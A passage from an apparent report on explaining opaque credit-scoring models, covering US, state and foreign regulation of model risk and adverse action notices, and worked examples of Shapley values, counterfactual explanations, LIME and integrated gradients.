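Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. Critics replied that the Supreme Court had used the words "on the basis of" in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact, and that Congress borrowed them three years later. A 1976 Senate report says courts may look at "the effects of a creditor's practices". Punitive damages under ECOA also depend partly on how intentional the violation was, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB answers that the provision may distinguish between degrees of intent.

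The critics' best textual argument comes from another part of the Fair Housing Act, on home loans. Its wording is close to ECOA's and also lacks any phrase about effects, yet the Supreme Court held that it covers disparate impact. The CFPB attributes that holding to a neighbouring exemption for property appraisers, which would be pointless unless the law covered unintentional discrimination. That is a fair distinction, but the CFPB concedes in a footnote that Congress added the exemption long after the original provision.

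Lower-court rulings support the critics less than NCLC's account of 50 years of agreement suggests. By the time Congress amended the Fair Housing Act, all nine federal appeals courts that had considered disparate impact claims under it had accepted them. Under ECOA, by the CFPB's count, two appeals courts have accepted such claims with little analysis, and two have assumed without deciding that the law allows them. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether ECOA does. Judges do not have to defer to the CFPB's reading, and the National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the rule.

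Critics also objected that intent is hard to prove when a neural network has found a pattern that nobody chose. The CFPB replies that deliberate proxies are still illegal, and that any other cases the statute leaves uncovered were Congress's choice. This reply does not address accidental proxies. A network could learn to treat applicants from certain postcodes as risky without its developers ever noticing, and under the new rule the unequal result would not by itself violate ECOA.

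### Massachusetts and a lender's drop-down menu

*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) describes a settlement that came two months after the CFPB withdrew its circulars. The lender, Earnest Operations, used models to decide on student loans and their interest rates. The state argued that violations of ECOA and Regulation B were also unfair or deceptive practices under its own consumer protection law. Earnest denied the allegations.

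According to the *Assurance of Discontinuance* from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, Earnest staff who refused an application chose up to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu left out educational inputs that the models used, such as the rank of an applicant's school. If the real reason was missing, staff picked another. Earnest later introduced a model to generate reasons, but it sometimes produced none. An employee then had to work out why the first model had refused the application, without any insight into how it had reached that decision.

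The state also objected to the "cohort default rate", the average rate at which a college's former students default on their loans. Earnest used it until September 2017 to score applicants for student loan refinancing. The state alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, and that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact.

Earnest's refinancing model began as a scorecard whose inputs and weights people had chosen by hand, so a simple model did not guarantee accurate notices. If the menu of reasons omits the true one, the notice will be wrong however easy the model is to read. The failures of the automatic reason generator are more like the problem of opacity, because staff could not recover an explanation when the software failed to give one.

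The settlement requires Earnest to have methods to ensure that it uses "interpretable models" for credit decisions. Earnest must also be able to check the accuracy of each reason on every notice. The first requirement goes further than Regulation B, which lets a lender use any model whose refusals it can explain accurately. But the settlement does not define "interpretable" and binds only Earnest. Another lender could treat it as a sign of what Massachusetts expects, but not as a general ban on neural networks.

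### New rules in Colorado and California

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI systems in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) dates the new act to 14 May 2026. The act covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers, and applies from 1 January 2027. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that it drops the requirement for companies to carry out impact assessments. It too therefore gives companies less reason to study their models in advance.

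According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the act will require a company to describe in plain language, within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, the role its tool played. People will also be able to ask for the personal data the tool used, have factual errors corrected, and request a meaningful review by a human. The attorney general will enforce the act.

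As with Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a description of the tool's role may reveal little about why credit was refused. In that case, a borrower would learn more about the refusal from the federal notice, but the right to human review would be new.

Much depends on rules that the attorney general must adopt by 1 January. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) sets out the US Chamber of Commerce's objections to a draft of 6 October. The Chamber wants a narrower test of when a tool materially influences a decision, and at least twelve months to comply once the rules are final. The attorney general's office has so far offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. The Chamber complains that this offer is not binding and is too indefinite for businesses to plan around. A legal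 challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay the act, though on 20 November *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave its starting date as 1 January.

California's rules on automated decisions begin to apply on the same day. They are regulations under the state's consumer privacy act, and Zweifel-Keegan points out that the act's limited scope may exclude many automated systems. For example, the act exempts personal information that financial institutions handle under the main federal law on financial privacy, so a Californian refused a loan will probably still depend mainly on the federal notice to learn why.

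## The duty of banks and insurers to understand their own models

A duty to give reasons helps only people whom a model has turned down. A model can also cause harm by accepting people, who then have no reason to complain or ask for an explanation. Suppose the lender is a bank, and its three-unit network accepts 10,000 borrowers with missed payments but low card use because it estimates their risk of default at 12 per cent. The bank earns $300 on each loan that is repaid and loses $1,700 on each default, so it expects a profit of $600,000. If the true risk is 20 per cent, the bank will lose $1 million instead.

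Supervisors, the public officials who oversee banks and insurers, want a bank to find mistakes in a lending model before it uses the model to make loans. A bank failure can harm depositors and other creditors, and public funds may have to rescue them. Supervisors therefore expect banks to practise model risk management, which means testing, documenting and controlling the models they rely on.

For 15 years, the standard text in the United States was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The agencies said model risk arises mainly when a model is wrong or when a bank uses a sound model for something it was not built to do, like a hospital using the pneumonia model to decide who needs urgent care.

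The agencies' main remedy was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who have no stake in the model and enough influence to get it changed. They thought a bank could not leave this to the staff who use the model, because people seldom question a result that benefits them. If a loan department meets its sales targets because a network approves too many applicants, it has little reason to ask why the network approves them. An independent reviewer will ask, but can judge the network only by its results if nobody can say what it relies on.

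### What a bank can test without understanding the model

The 2011 guidance divided validation, the formal review of a model, into three parts: outcomes analysis, ongoing monitoring and an evaluation of the model's conceptual soundness. Opacity causes the least trouble for outcomes analysis, which compares the model's predictions with what happened. One form, back-testing, makes this comparison over a period whose data were not used to build the model.

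For example, if the bank followed 1,000 borrowers whose predicted risk of default was 12 per cent, it should expect about 120 defaults. If the estimate is right and borrowers default independently, the number will fall between 100 and 140 about 95 per cent of the time. With 150 defaults, the bank would have good reason to think the estimate was too low, even if it knew nothing about the network's weights.

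The bank also has to choose the right measure of a model's performance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2021), a handbook for bank examiners, distinguished a model's ability to rank people by risk from the accuracy of its predictions. Lenders often measure ranking by the AUC, the probability that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. If everyone's true risk were twice what the network predicted, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same. But applicants accepted at a predicted risk of 8 per cent would have a true risk of 16 per cent, and the bank would lose money on them.

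Outcomes analysis cannot fully test this network, because the bank never sees whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid. The bank can check the figures of 5, 8 and 12 per cent against its own customers, but not the 35 per cent. It can therefore use its results to confirm every part of the network except the 20 points that the third unit adds. Loan officers may sometimes override the network and accept someone it rates at 35 per cent, which gives the bank a little evidence, but they will probably choose people who look reliable in other ways.

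Banks also have to wait for results, since a borrower may take a year or more to default, and by then the bank has made many more loans. The Federal Reserve and OCC recommended early-warning measures for models with long forecast horizons, but did not accept them as a substitute for back-testing. When defaults exceed the expected range, the bank has to find out whether the model left something out, combined its inputs wrongly, or was sound and the excess was due to chance. The number of defaults seldom shows which of these is the cause.

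### Where opacity gets in the way

Conceptual soundness is the quality of a model's design, assumptions and construction, as distinct from its results. With a scorecard, a reviewer can check whether the points for each characteristic make sense and whether the data support them. In 2011 the agencies expected a model's theory and logic to be well documented, and generally supported by published research and sound industry practice. A bank can describe how it trained a large network, but no economic theory predicts what the network's thousands of weights should be.

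For the small network, the reviewer would mainly ask where the 20 points came from. Suppose the bank's data include only 40 people with both marks, of whom 14 defaulted. That gives the 35 per cent, but with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be between about 20 and 50 per cent. Refusing such people looks safe, since even 20 per cent is above the bank's limit of 15, but using the 35 per cent to set interest rates would be rash. If most of the 40 lived in a town where a large factory had closed, the third unit may have learned the effect of the closure, which would not help predict defaults elsewhere.

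The reviewer can ask these questions because the third unit has an obvious meaning. In a large network, the same weakness might be spread over hundreds of units, and nobody would know that the model depended on those 40 people.

A reviewer can find some weaknesses of this kind without looking inside the model. The Federal Reserve and OCC advised banks to use sensitivity analysis, in which a reviewer makes small changes to the inputs and checks that the output moves by a reasonable amount. They added that changing several inputs at once can reveal unexpected interactions. In the small network, this test would expose the extra 20 points to a reviewer who had never seen the formula.

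A reviewer could also train the network ten times from different starting points. If the estimate for people with both marks ranged from 22 to 45 per cent, the bank would know not to rely on it. These methods help the people responsible for a network understand it better, but with hundreds of inputs, a reviewer can test only a small share of the possible combinations and may not think to test an important one.

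Once a model is in use, a bank that cannot explain it can still check whether the data are correct, whether anyone has altered the code without permission, and how often staff override the output. Opacity is more of an obstacle when conditions change. Suppose the government lets borrowers postpone their payments during a crisis, and lenders stop recording postponed payments as missed. If the bank knows that its network relies heavily on missed payments, it can see at once that the network will underestimate risk. Otherwise, it may notice unusual inputs but may have to wait for the defaults to learn how much they matter.

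The best argument for understanding a model even when its record is excellent is that the record only shows how the model performed under the conditions in which the bank compiled it. US bank regulators warned in 2011 that validation is especially important in good times, when estimates of risk can become too optimistic. A network trained during several years of low unemployment could pass every back-test and still have learned nothing about recessions.

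### The American guidance and its replacement

The 2011 guidance advised banks to restrict or suspend a model with significant deficiencies, and to reject one whose deficiencies were too severe to fix. It did not mention neural networks or ban any type of model, but an examiner could have argued that a network whose design nobody could justify should be rejected. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the guidance was widely seen as too prescriptive, and as unclear in important places.

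On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's point-by-point comparison, describes a shift towards general principles that leave more to each bank. These are the changes that matter most for opaque models:

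| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that applies theory to turn data into estimates | Only a "complex" method of this kind, which leaves out simple arithmetic and most rule-based software |
| Which banks it concerns | No size limit from the Federal Reserve or the OCC | Mainly those with assets over $30 billion |
| How often to review a model | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
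| Theory behind the design | Banks should document it and compare it with alternatives | Evaluating it may be important for some models, while other checks may be more practical for others |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| If a bank departs from it | Not binding, but linked to "supervisory expectations" | No supervisory criticism for that alone |

The change concerning theory is the most helpful one for a bank that uses a neural network. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies give "interpretability measures" and benchmarking, which means comparing a model with other models, as examples of more practical checks. They do not define interpretability measures, so the phrase could cover Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its inputs, or a rough ranking of which inputs matter most overall. They also do not say how accurately such a measure must reflect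 what the model computes. The research organisation FinRegLab (2026) reports that familiarity with machine learning varies widely, and that this has made it harder for banks to adopt the technology. Banks and examiners may therefore disagree about which measures are good enough.

Because the two examples are joined by "or", a bank could also read them as permission to benchmark a network without explaining it. Benchmarking alone would be a weak check on the small network. A conventional scorecard gives much the same answers for three of the four types of applicant, but estimates the risk of those with both marks at 18 per cent instead of 35. A bank adopts a network because it expects better results than the scorecard gives in cases like this, so the two models will tend to disagree where the bank most needs reassurance. The comparison shows which applicants to investigate, but not which model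 is right about them. The 2011 guidance already warned that a difference from a benchmark does not prove a model wrong, and that close agreement can give a bank false comfort.

The 2026 guidance also makes it harder to say that banks have a duty to understand their models, because it sets no enforceable standards and a bank that ignores it will not face criticism. However, the agencies keep the right, in a footnote, to act against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner who objects to an unexplained network would therefore have to show that using it endangers the bank or breaks the law. That may be difficult before any losses appear, when the objection would be most useful.

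The agencies still treat complexity as a source of risk, and expect closer oversight of models that affect large portfolios or important decisions. A network that decides on most of a large bank's personal loans would clearly qualify. But they have narrowed the definition of model risk. The 2011 definition covered "adverse consequences" in general and gave damage to a bank's reputation as an example, while the new one refers to adverse *financial* consequences. If a network refuses 1,000 people who would have repaid, the bank loses $300 in earnings on each of them, or $300,000 in all. The harm to those people is left out of the calculation unless it leads to fines or lawsuits.

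When a bank buys a model, the vendor may refuse to reveal how it works, as happened to Houston's school district with its teacher ratings. The agencies accept that a bank may not receive the code, data or method, but still regard it as sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design and the data behind it. Sullivan & Cromwell note that the earlier guidance also included planning for the loss of a vendor, which the new text does not explicitly require.

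The new guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers other neural networks, such as one that turns a credit file into a probability of default. It does not cover a language model that reads an applicant's bank statements and recommends a decision, even though that model is more opaque.

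Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argued in August that this leaves banks to govern their riskiest and least understood systems "with no rulebook", and called for the exclusion to be reversed. The agencies answer that a bank's general risk management still applies to these systems. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new guidance, the agencies also planned to ask for information about how banks use AI. Their position is reasonable in the short term, since rules written for statistical models may not suit a system whose supplier updates it every few weeks, but it does not explain why a bank should have less guidance in the meantime.

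### A framework for examiners

The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for the examiners who inspect national banks. The name is misleading because, following an executive order from September, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" for what it used to call artificial intelligence. The framework therefore concerns systems that banks already use, including those for credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service.

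The OCC suggests that banks may classify a system by the consequences of failure, its authority to act, and the degree of human oversight, rather than by its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. By the same logic, the three-unit network would need stricter controls if it automatically refused applicants than a huge language model that only summarised meetings, even though anyone can read the small network's formula.

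Ranking models by the consequences of a mistake is a sensible way to decide which to examine first. Earnest's scorecard led to inaccurate notices even though people had chosen every weight in it. The OCC had already told examiners in 2021 that controls on AI should match the risk of the function it supports. But ranking by consequence does not help much in choosing between two models for the same job. If a scorecard and a large network both decide on car loans, the consequences of a mistake are the same, but staff are much more likely to find the mistake in the scorecard.

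Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary of the framework, lists explainability among the factors a bank may consider when it assesses a use of AI, along with whether the decision is reversible, how it affects customers, and how sensitive the data are. The section on compliance warns that a system's complexity and opacity may make it harder to explain an outcome or to notice that the bank has broken a rule. Because explainability is only one factor, a bank could give an opaque network a higher risk rating, add more human review and testing, and go on using it.

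The framework is even less binding than the April guidance. It creates no expectations for banks, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks do not have to use it to assess themselves. The OCC adds in a footnote that the framework applies more to generative and agentic systems, because the April guidance already covers other AI models. The April guidance is therefore the main reference for a bank with an ordinary credit-scoring network.

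Better Markets criticised the framework on 23 November. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports the group's main objection, that a model may reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, and that the OCC leaves banks to work out how AI affects fair lending. Evan LeFlore, who directs the group's work on AI, asked how a bank that cannot explain a refusal can "claim its processes are credible".

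The OCC could reply that other laws deal with refused applicants. The Morrison Foerster summary confirms that, under the framework, a bank's legal obligations do not change when it uses AI, so it must still send each refused applicant a notice with specific and accurate reasons. This answers part of the objection, because the guaranteed explanation that Better Markets wants for every adverse credit decision made with AI would largely repeat existing law.

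The objection is stronger as a point about enforcement. An applicant who receives a letter citing "missed payments" cannot tell whether that was the real reason, but an examiner inside the bank can take 200 refusals, run the network again without the stated reason, and see how often the decision changes. If the OCC does not ask examiners to do this, a bank could send plausible but inaccurate notices for years. Better Markets also wants independent audits of lending models, which could serve the same purpose and would go further than the current federal rules.

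Phillip Basil, also of Better Markets, said that the framework omits the principle that a bank's board and senior managers are ultimately responsible for its risks. According to the Morrison Foerster summary, the framework does discuss both groups, but only as people who "may" set limits and assign responsibilities. Basil also called the OCC inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk. He has a point, because under the framework examiners should not treat it as one and banks need not define a separate appetite for AI risk, yet a later section suggests that boards may define one.

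### Supervisors outside the United States

The strictest expectations apply when a bank uses a model to calculate how much capital it needs. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors suffer. With a supervisor's permission, a large bank may base this calculation on its own estimates of default risk. Lower estimates reduce the capital it needs, so the bank gains from a model that is too optimistic, and the supervisor cannot rely on the bank's self-interest to correct the mistake.

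The European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, added machine learning to its guide to internal models in 2025. It expects models that use machine learning to be adequately explainable and to perform well enough to justify their complexity. A bank that could not explain its neural network would struggle to get permission to use it for capital calculations, which in effect bars the network from that use. The guide does not cover all the other ways a bank might use the network.

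In the same year, the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, published a paper on managing explanations that considers a cap as an alternative. The paper points out that explanation methods can be inaccurate and unstable, and that strict requirements could keep banks from using models that perform better. It suggests that supervisors could accept less explainable models if other safeguards are strong enough. For capital, supervisors could limit such models to certain kinds of exposure or apply an output floor, a minimum based on a standard formula. If the formula requires €100 million of capital and the network's estimates imply €50 million, a bank subject to a floor of 72.5 per cent, the figure in the international Basel standards, would have to hold €72.5 million. The floor limits the harm from a model that underestimates risk, but it does not help anyone find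 the error.

Canada's Guideline E-23, which takes effect in May 2027, covers AI and other models at federally regulated insurers as well as banks. It calls for stricter controls on riskier models and requires institutions to consider explainability, among other factors. It allows an opaque model if the institution can manage the risk, so it is closer to the American approach than to the European Central Bank's, though its expectations are firmer than those in SR 26-2.

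A 2025 opinion from the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority explains how existing EU insurance law applies to AI systems that the AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk, which include most models for car and home insurance. The authority expects insurers to be able to explain a system's results, in more detail to supervisors and auditors and more simply to customers. If a complete explanation is not possible, an insurer can compensate with other measures, such as closer human oversight. An insurer could therefore keep using a network that raises premiums for night driving even if its staff could not fully explain its results, but it would have to show its supervisor what other steps it was taking to detect mistakes.

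## Methods for explaining a model, and how they entered economic use

A lender that uses an opaque network must still give reasons to the people it refuses and evidence to its supervisor, so it needs post-hoc explanations. Shapley values rank the inputs by how much each one raised a prediction, which suits the US requirement that lenders name the principal reasons for a refusal. Counterfactual explanations show what would have changed the decision, and were proposed for automated decisions with the GDPR in mind. Developers and validators also use local surrogate models and gradients to check what a network relies on. Most of these methods began in computer science, but by 2019 Bank of England staff were adapting them to questions about mortgages and unemployment.

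### Dividing a score among the inputs

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how the members of a team should divide their joint earnings when each member's value depends on who else is on the team. He imagined the members joining one at a time, credited each with the rise in earnings when she joined, and averaged these credits over every possible order of joining. To explain a model's prediction, one treats the inputs as the members and the prediction as the earnings.

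The lender's three-unit network refused an applicant with both missed payments and high card use, whose predicted risk was 35 per cent. Suppose the lender compares her with a reference applicant who has neither mark and a predicted risk of 5 per cent. It changes the reference applicant into the refused one, one input at a time:

| Order | Effect of missed payments | Effect of high card use |
|---|---|---|
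| Missed payments first | 5 → 12, or 7 points | 12 → 35, or 23 points |
| Card use first | 8 → 35, or 27 points | 5 → 8, or 3 points |
| Average (Shapley value) | (7 + 27)/2 = 17 points | (3 + 23)/2 = 13 points |

The two shares add up to 30 points, the whole gap between 5 and 35. For a model with n inputs, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give the share of input i as

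φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. In Baseline Shapley, the version they recommend, v(S) is the prediction for an imaginary person who has the applicant's values for the inputs in S and the reference applicant's values for the rest. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, S is either empty or contains only the other input, and the fraction is one half in both cases.

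Shapley values are the only way of dividing the total that satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the gap between the applicant's prediction and the reference.
- **Dummy:** an input that never affects the prediction gets nothing.
- **Symmetry:** two inputs that always have the same effect get the same share.
- **Linearity:** if a model is the sum of two smaller models, an input's share is the sum of its shares in each.

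These axioms allow only one way to divide the points in the small network. Linearity lets the lender treat the three hidden units separately. The first unit's 7 points go to missed payments and the second unit's 3 points go to card use, because the other input is a dummy in each. The two inputs are interchangeable in the third unit, so each gets 10 of its 20 points. The totals are again 17 for missed payments and 13 for card use. The equal split is reasonable because neither input produces any of the 20 points without the other, but the totals no longer show that those points came from the combination.

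The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of inputs. Thirty inputs have more than a billion possible sets, so software usually estimates the shares from a sample of orders. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), from the model risk department of the bank Wells Fargo, show that if a model contains interactions only between pairs of inputs, four evaluations per pair are enough, or 1,740 for 30 inputs.

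Nair and colleagues prefer to divide the gap in log odds, the scale on which lenders usually fit such models. This makes little difference for the refused applicant, because missed payments account for 60 per cent of the gap in log odds and 57 per cent in percentage points.

### How the reference applicant changes the answer

The choice of reference matters far more. The lender could just as well have compared the refused applicant with someone it accepted despite missed payments:

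| Reference applicant | Predicted risk | Share of missed payments | Share of high card use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither mark | 5% | 17 | 13 |
| Missed payments only | 12% | 0 | 23 |
| High card use only | 8% | 27 | 0 |
| Average over a mix of accepted applicants | 6.3% | 17.3 | 11.4 |

If both people have missed payments, that input cannot account for any difference between them, and card use gets all 23 points. The leading reason has changed, although the applicant and the network are the same. The last row assumes that of every 100 accepted applicants, 70 have neither missed payments nor high card use, 10 have only missed payments and 20 have only high card use. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, proved that an input's share when an applicant is compared with such a group is the average of its shares when the applicant is compared with each member.

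They conclude that a Shapley value explains a prediction by contrast, as in "why 35 per cent and not 12?", and that whoever wants the explanation should choose the comparison deliberately. They tested this on a model trained on data from the online lender Lending Club. The model put a high-income borrower's risk at 28 per cent, enough for a refusal. When the borrower was compared with all applicants, the number of recently opened accounts contributed 10 percentage points, while credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio contributed almost nothing. A lender using this comparison would have had no ground for mentioning those three factors, yet they contributed 2, 2 and 3 points when the borrower was compared with accepted applicants only.

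Averages can also hide large effects. In a model of bicycle rentals, Merrick and Taly found that the hour of the day had the largest share in over 60 per cent of the individual comparisons, but its average share was tiny because the positive and negative values cancelled out. They therefore recommend looking at the spread, and calculating a confidence interval when the references are a sample. If the lender drew 100 references from the mix in the table, its estimate for missed payments would be accurate to within about 1.4 points, which is enough to rank the two reasons. In the bicycle model, the interval for the hour of the day with 100 references ran from −36 to 15, so even the sign was unknown.

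Researchers who explain image classifiers often use a completely black picture as a neutral reference, but a credit file has no equivalent. An applicant with zero income, for instance, is not neutral. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that such a reference rarely exists for data in tables, and that using zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the result.

Nair and colleagues list the reference points a bank could compare an applicant with. A common choice is an ideal applicant, with values at or near the best on every input, although they think a median would be more reasonable. The bank could also use the nearest point at which it would have accepted the applicant, or the nearest one she could reach by changing only what she can control. The nearest point is the most favourable to her, but it differs from person to person, which makes the bank's practice harder to explain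 to many customers. It also depends on an acceptance boundary that the bank has only estimated.

The shares satisfy the axioms whichever reference the lender picks, so the axioms give no basis for choosing one. Merrick and Taly mention speculation that Shapley values may be the only method that complies with the GDPR because of their mathematical guarantees. Sundararajan and Najmi's objection refutes that idea. There are many ways to apply Shapley's formula to a model, and they give very different results, so the proof of uniqueness does not single out one explanation.

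### From shares to principal reasons

To write an adverse action notice, a US lender ranks the inputs by their shares and puts the largest into words. With the reference applicant who has neither mark, the notice would list missed payments first and a high card balance second. With the reference applicant who has only missed payments, the list would shrink to one item:

> Our principal reason is:
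>
> - a high balance on your credit card compared with its limit

The shorter notice comes from comparing her with people who only just passed, a method the CFPB accepts. In this network, those people have missed payments and low card use, and their 12 per cent is the closest to the limit of 15. However, the lender would also have accepted her with high card use and a clean payment record, so it is hard to argue that missed payments were not a principal reason.

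*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes the educational purpose of these notices as helping people see where they fell short, so that they can improve or correct errors. The shorter notice helps the applicant improve because it names the one thing she can fix, but if the missed payments belong to someone else with the same name, she will not learn of the error from this letter. The lender could avoid the problem by using the whole mix of accepted applicants, which gives both inputs a substantial share.

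The same reversal occurs in more realistic data. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated an applicant with a recent serious delinquency who was using 53 per cent of her available credit. When they compared her with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, delinquency was the leading reason. Revolving credit, which includes card debt, became the leading reason when they compared her only with narrow passers whose payment histories were more like hers and who used 27 per cent of their credit on average. A lender should fix and record its method in advance, because otherwise it can choose the reason by changing the comparison after seeing the result.

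### Inputs that move together

A lender must also choose a replacement for each input it leaves out. SHAP, the best-known version of the method, originally used values typical of people who share the included inputs. Merrick and Taly show how this can go wrong with a model that recommends movers for a removal company and accepts all men and no women. In their data, 50 per cent of applicants are men who lift well, 40 per cent are men who do not, and 10 per cent are women who do not. The average score is therefore 0.9, and a man who lifts well scores 1.

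The explanation has to divide the gap of 0.1 between sex and lifting. If sex comes first, it accounts for the whole gap. If lifting comes first, it accounts for the whole gap instead, because knowing that someone lifts well already implies that he is a man. Averaging the two orders gives each input 0.05, so a rule against women would look half based on strength, even though the model doesn't use lifting.

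Baseline Shapley avoids this mistake by taking the missing values from the reference applicant regardless of the other inputs. However, it may run the model on combinations of values that no applicant could have. If the lender combines one person's card balance with another's limit, the recorded share of credit in use will not match the two figures. Sudjianto and Burakov deal with this by treating balance, limit and share in use as a single block, which the lender replaces all at once.

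### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of someone who is refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and told that £45,000 would have been enough. They argued that an explanation should help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, and that none of this requires describing the model's internal logic.

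To find a counterfactual, a computer reverses the procedure of training. Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the weights, while the search holds the weights fixed and adjusts the applicant's data. It looks for a new set of inputs, x′, that makes the following sum as small as possible:

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's prediction for the altered applicant and y′ is the target, such as a risk of 15 per cent. The second term, d, measures how far the altered applicant is from the real one. The computer gradually increases λ, which raises the penalty for missing the target, until the prediction is close enough. Starting the search from several random points can produce different counterfactuals.

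Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the typical spread of that input, measured as the median distance from the median, and adding up the results. Suppose a larger network would accept someone who either earned £15,000 more or reduced her card use by 20 percentage points. If the typical spreads are £10,000 and 25 points, the distances are 1.5 and 0.8, so the computer would suggest reducing card use. Adding up absolute changes also favours altering only a few inputs, which makes the result easier to state.

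They tried this on a network with 40 hidden units that predicted students' grades in their first year of law school from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. For each student, they looked for the smallest change that would have led to an average prediction. At first they used a cruder distance measure, which produced impossible values, including a negative grade average. With a better measure, they found that an exam score of 34.0 would have been enough for one white student. For both black students in the sample, the nearest counterfactual also changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not prove that race was irrelevant, because it reveals only some of the facts on which the decision depended.

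There are two counterfactuals in the lender's three-unit network, because removing either mark would have brought the applicant's risk below 15 per cent. Each changes one yes-or-no input, so counting the changes does not show which is closer. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several counterfactuals in such cases. Here the applicant can use one to see which record to check for mistakes and the other to see what to change, although paying down her card will help only if the lender has not changed its model by the time she reapplies.

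A counterfactual can also mislead if it changes one fact but not the others that would change with it in real life. A person who raises her income by changing jobs will have a shorter record with her employer, which might count against her. Wachter and colleagues accept that their method ignores such links. They think a model of cause and effect would be very hard to build and to explain to lay people, and unnecessary for someone who mainly wants to check her data for mistakes. They also allow for counterfactuals that change several inputs together, such as income and career.

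Wachter and colleagues proposed that companies voluntarily offer counterfactuals for both good and bad decisions, even when a human was involved. The CJEU's 2025 ruling against Dun & Bradstreet has since brought the idea much closer to a legal duty, at least for fully automated refusals. Finance researchers were slow to adopt counterfactuals. When Yeo and colleagues reviewed 69 papers on explainable AI in finance in 2023, most of the explanations dealt only with the facts of the case, and the reviewers had to search specifically for counterfactual ones.

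Counterfactuals and Shapley values are more closely related than they look. If the lender's reference applicant is a counterfactual one, identical to the real applicant except for low card use, the Shapley formula gives all 23 points to card use. The shorter notice is in effect a counterfactual without the sentence telling the applicant what to do.

### Local surrogate models and gradients

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, uses a simple model to approximate the network's predictions for cases similar to one applicant's. The lender creates many slightly altered copies of her file and records the network's prediction for each. It then fits a linear model to these predictions, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original, and uses the coefficients as the explanation.

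The result depends on what counts as near. If the lender uses only the refused applicant and the two people who each differ from her in one respect, the linear model fits perfectly, with 27 points for missed payments and 23 for card use. These figures are useful to someone who wants to know how much each mark adds to her predicted risk. But the same model would give an applicant with neither mark a default risk of −15 per cent. If the lender instead gives all four types of applicant equal weight, the coefficients are 17 and 13, and the linear model matches none of the four predictions.

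Nair and colleagues reject LIME for adverse action notices when the refused applicant and the accepted one are far apart, because LIME's single linear model may fit poorly over that distance. Wachter and colleagues doubt that lay people could use such explanations, because they would have to understand where the approximation stops holding. LIME is more useful to developers, who can compare the simple model with the network and notice when the network relies on an input that should not matter.

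A gradient is the rate at which the prediction changes as one input moves slightly. Calculating it requires access to the network itself, and training software already calculates similar quantities. If the lender's inputs could take values between 0 and 1, the gradients for the refused applicant would be 27 and 23. Near the applicant with neither mark, they would be 7 and 3, which would not reveal the 20 points added when both marks are present.

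A method called integrated gradients solves this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from the reference applicant to the real one. Its formula is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

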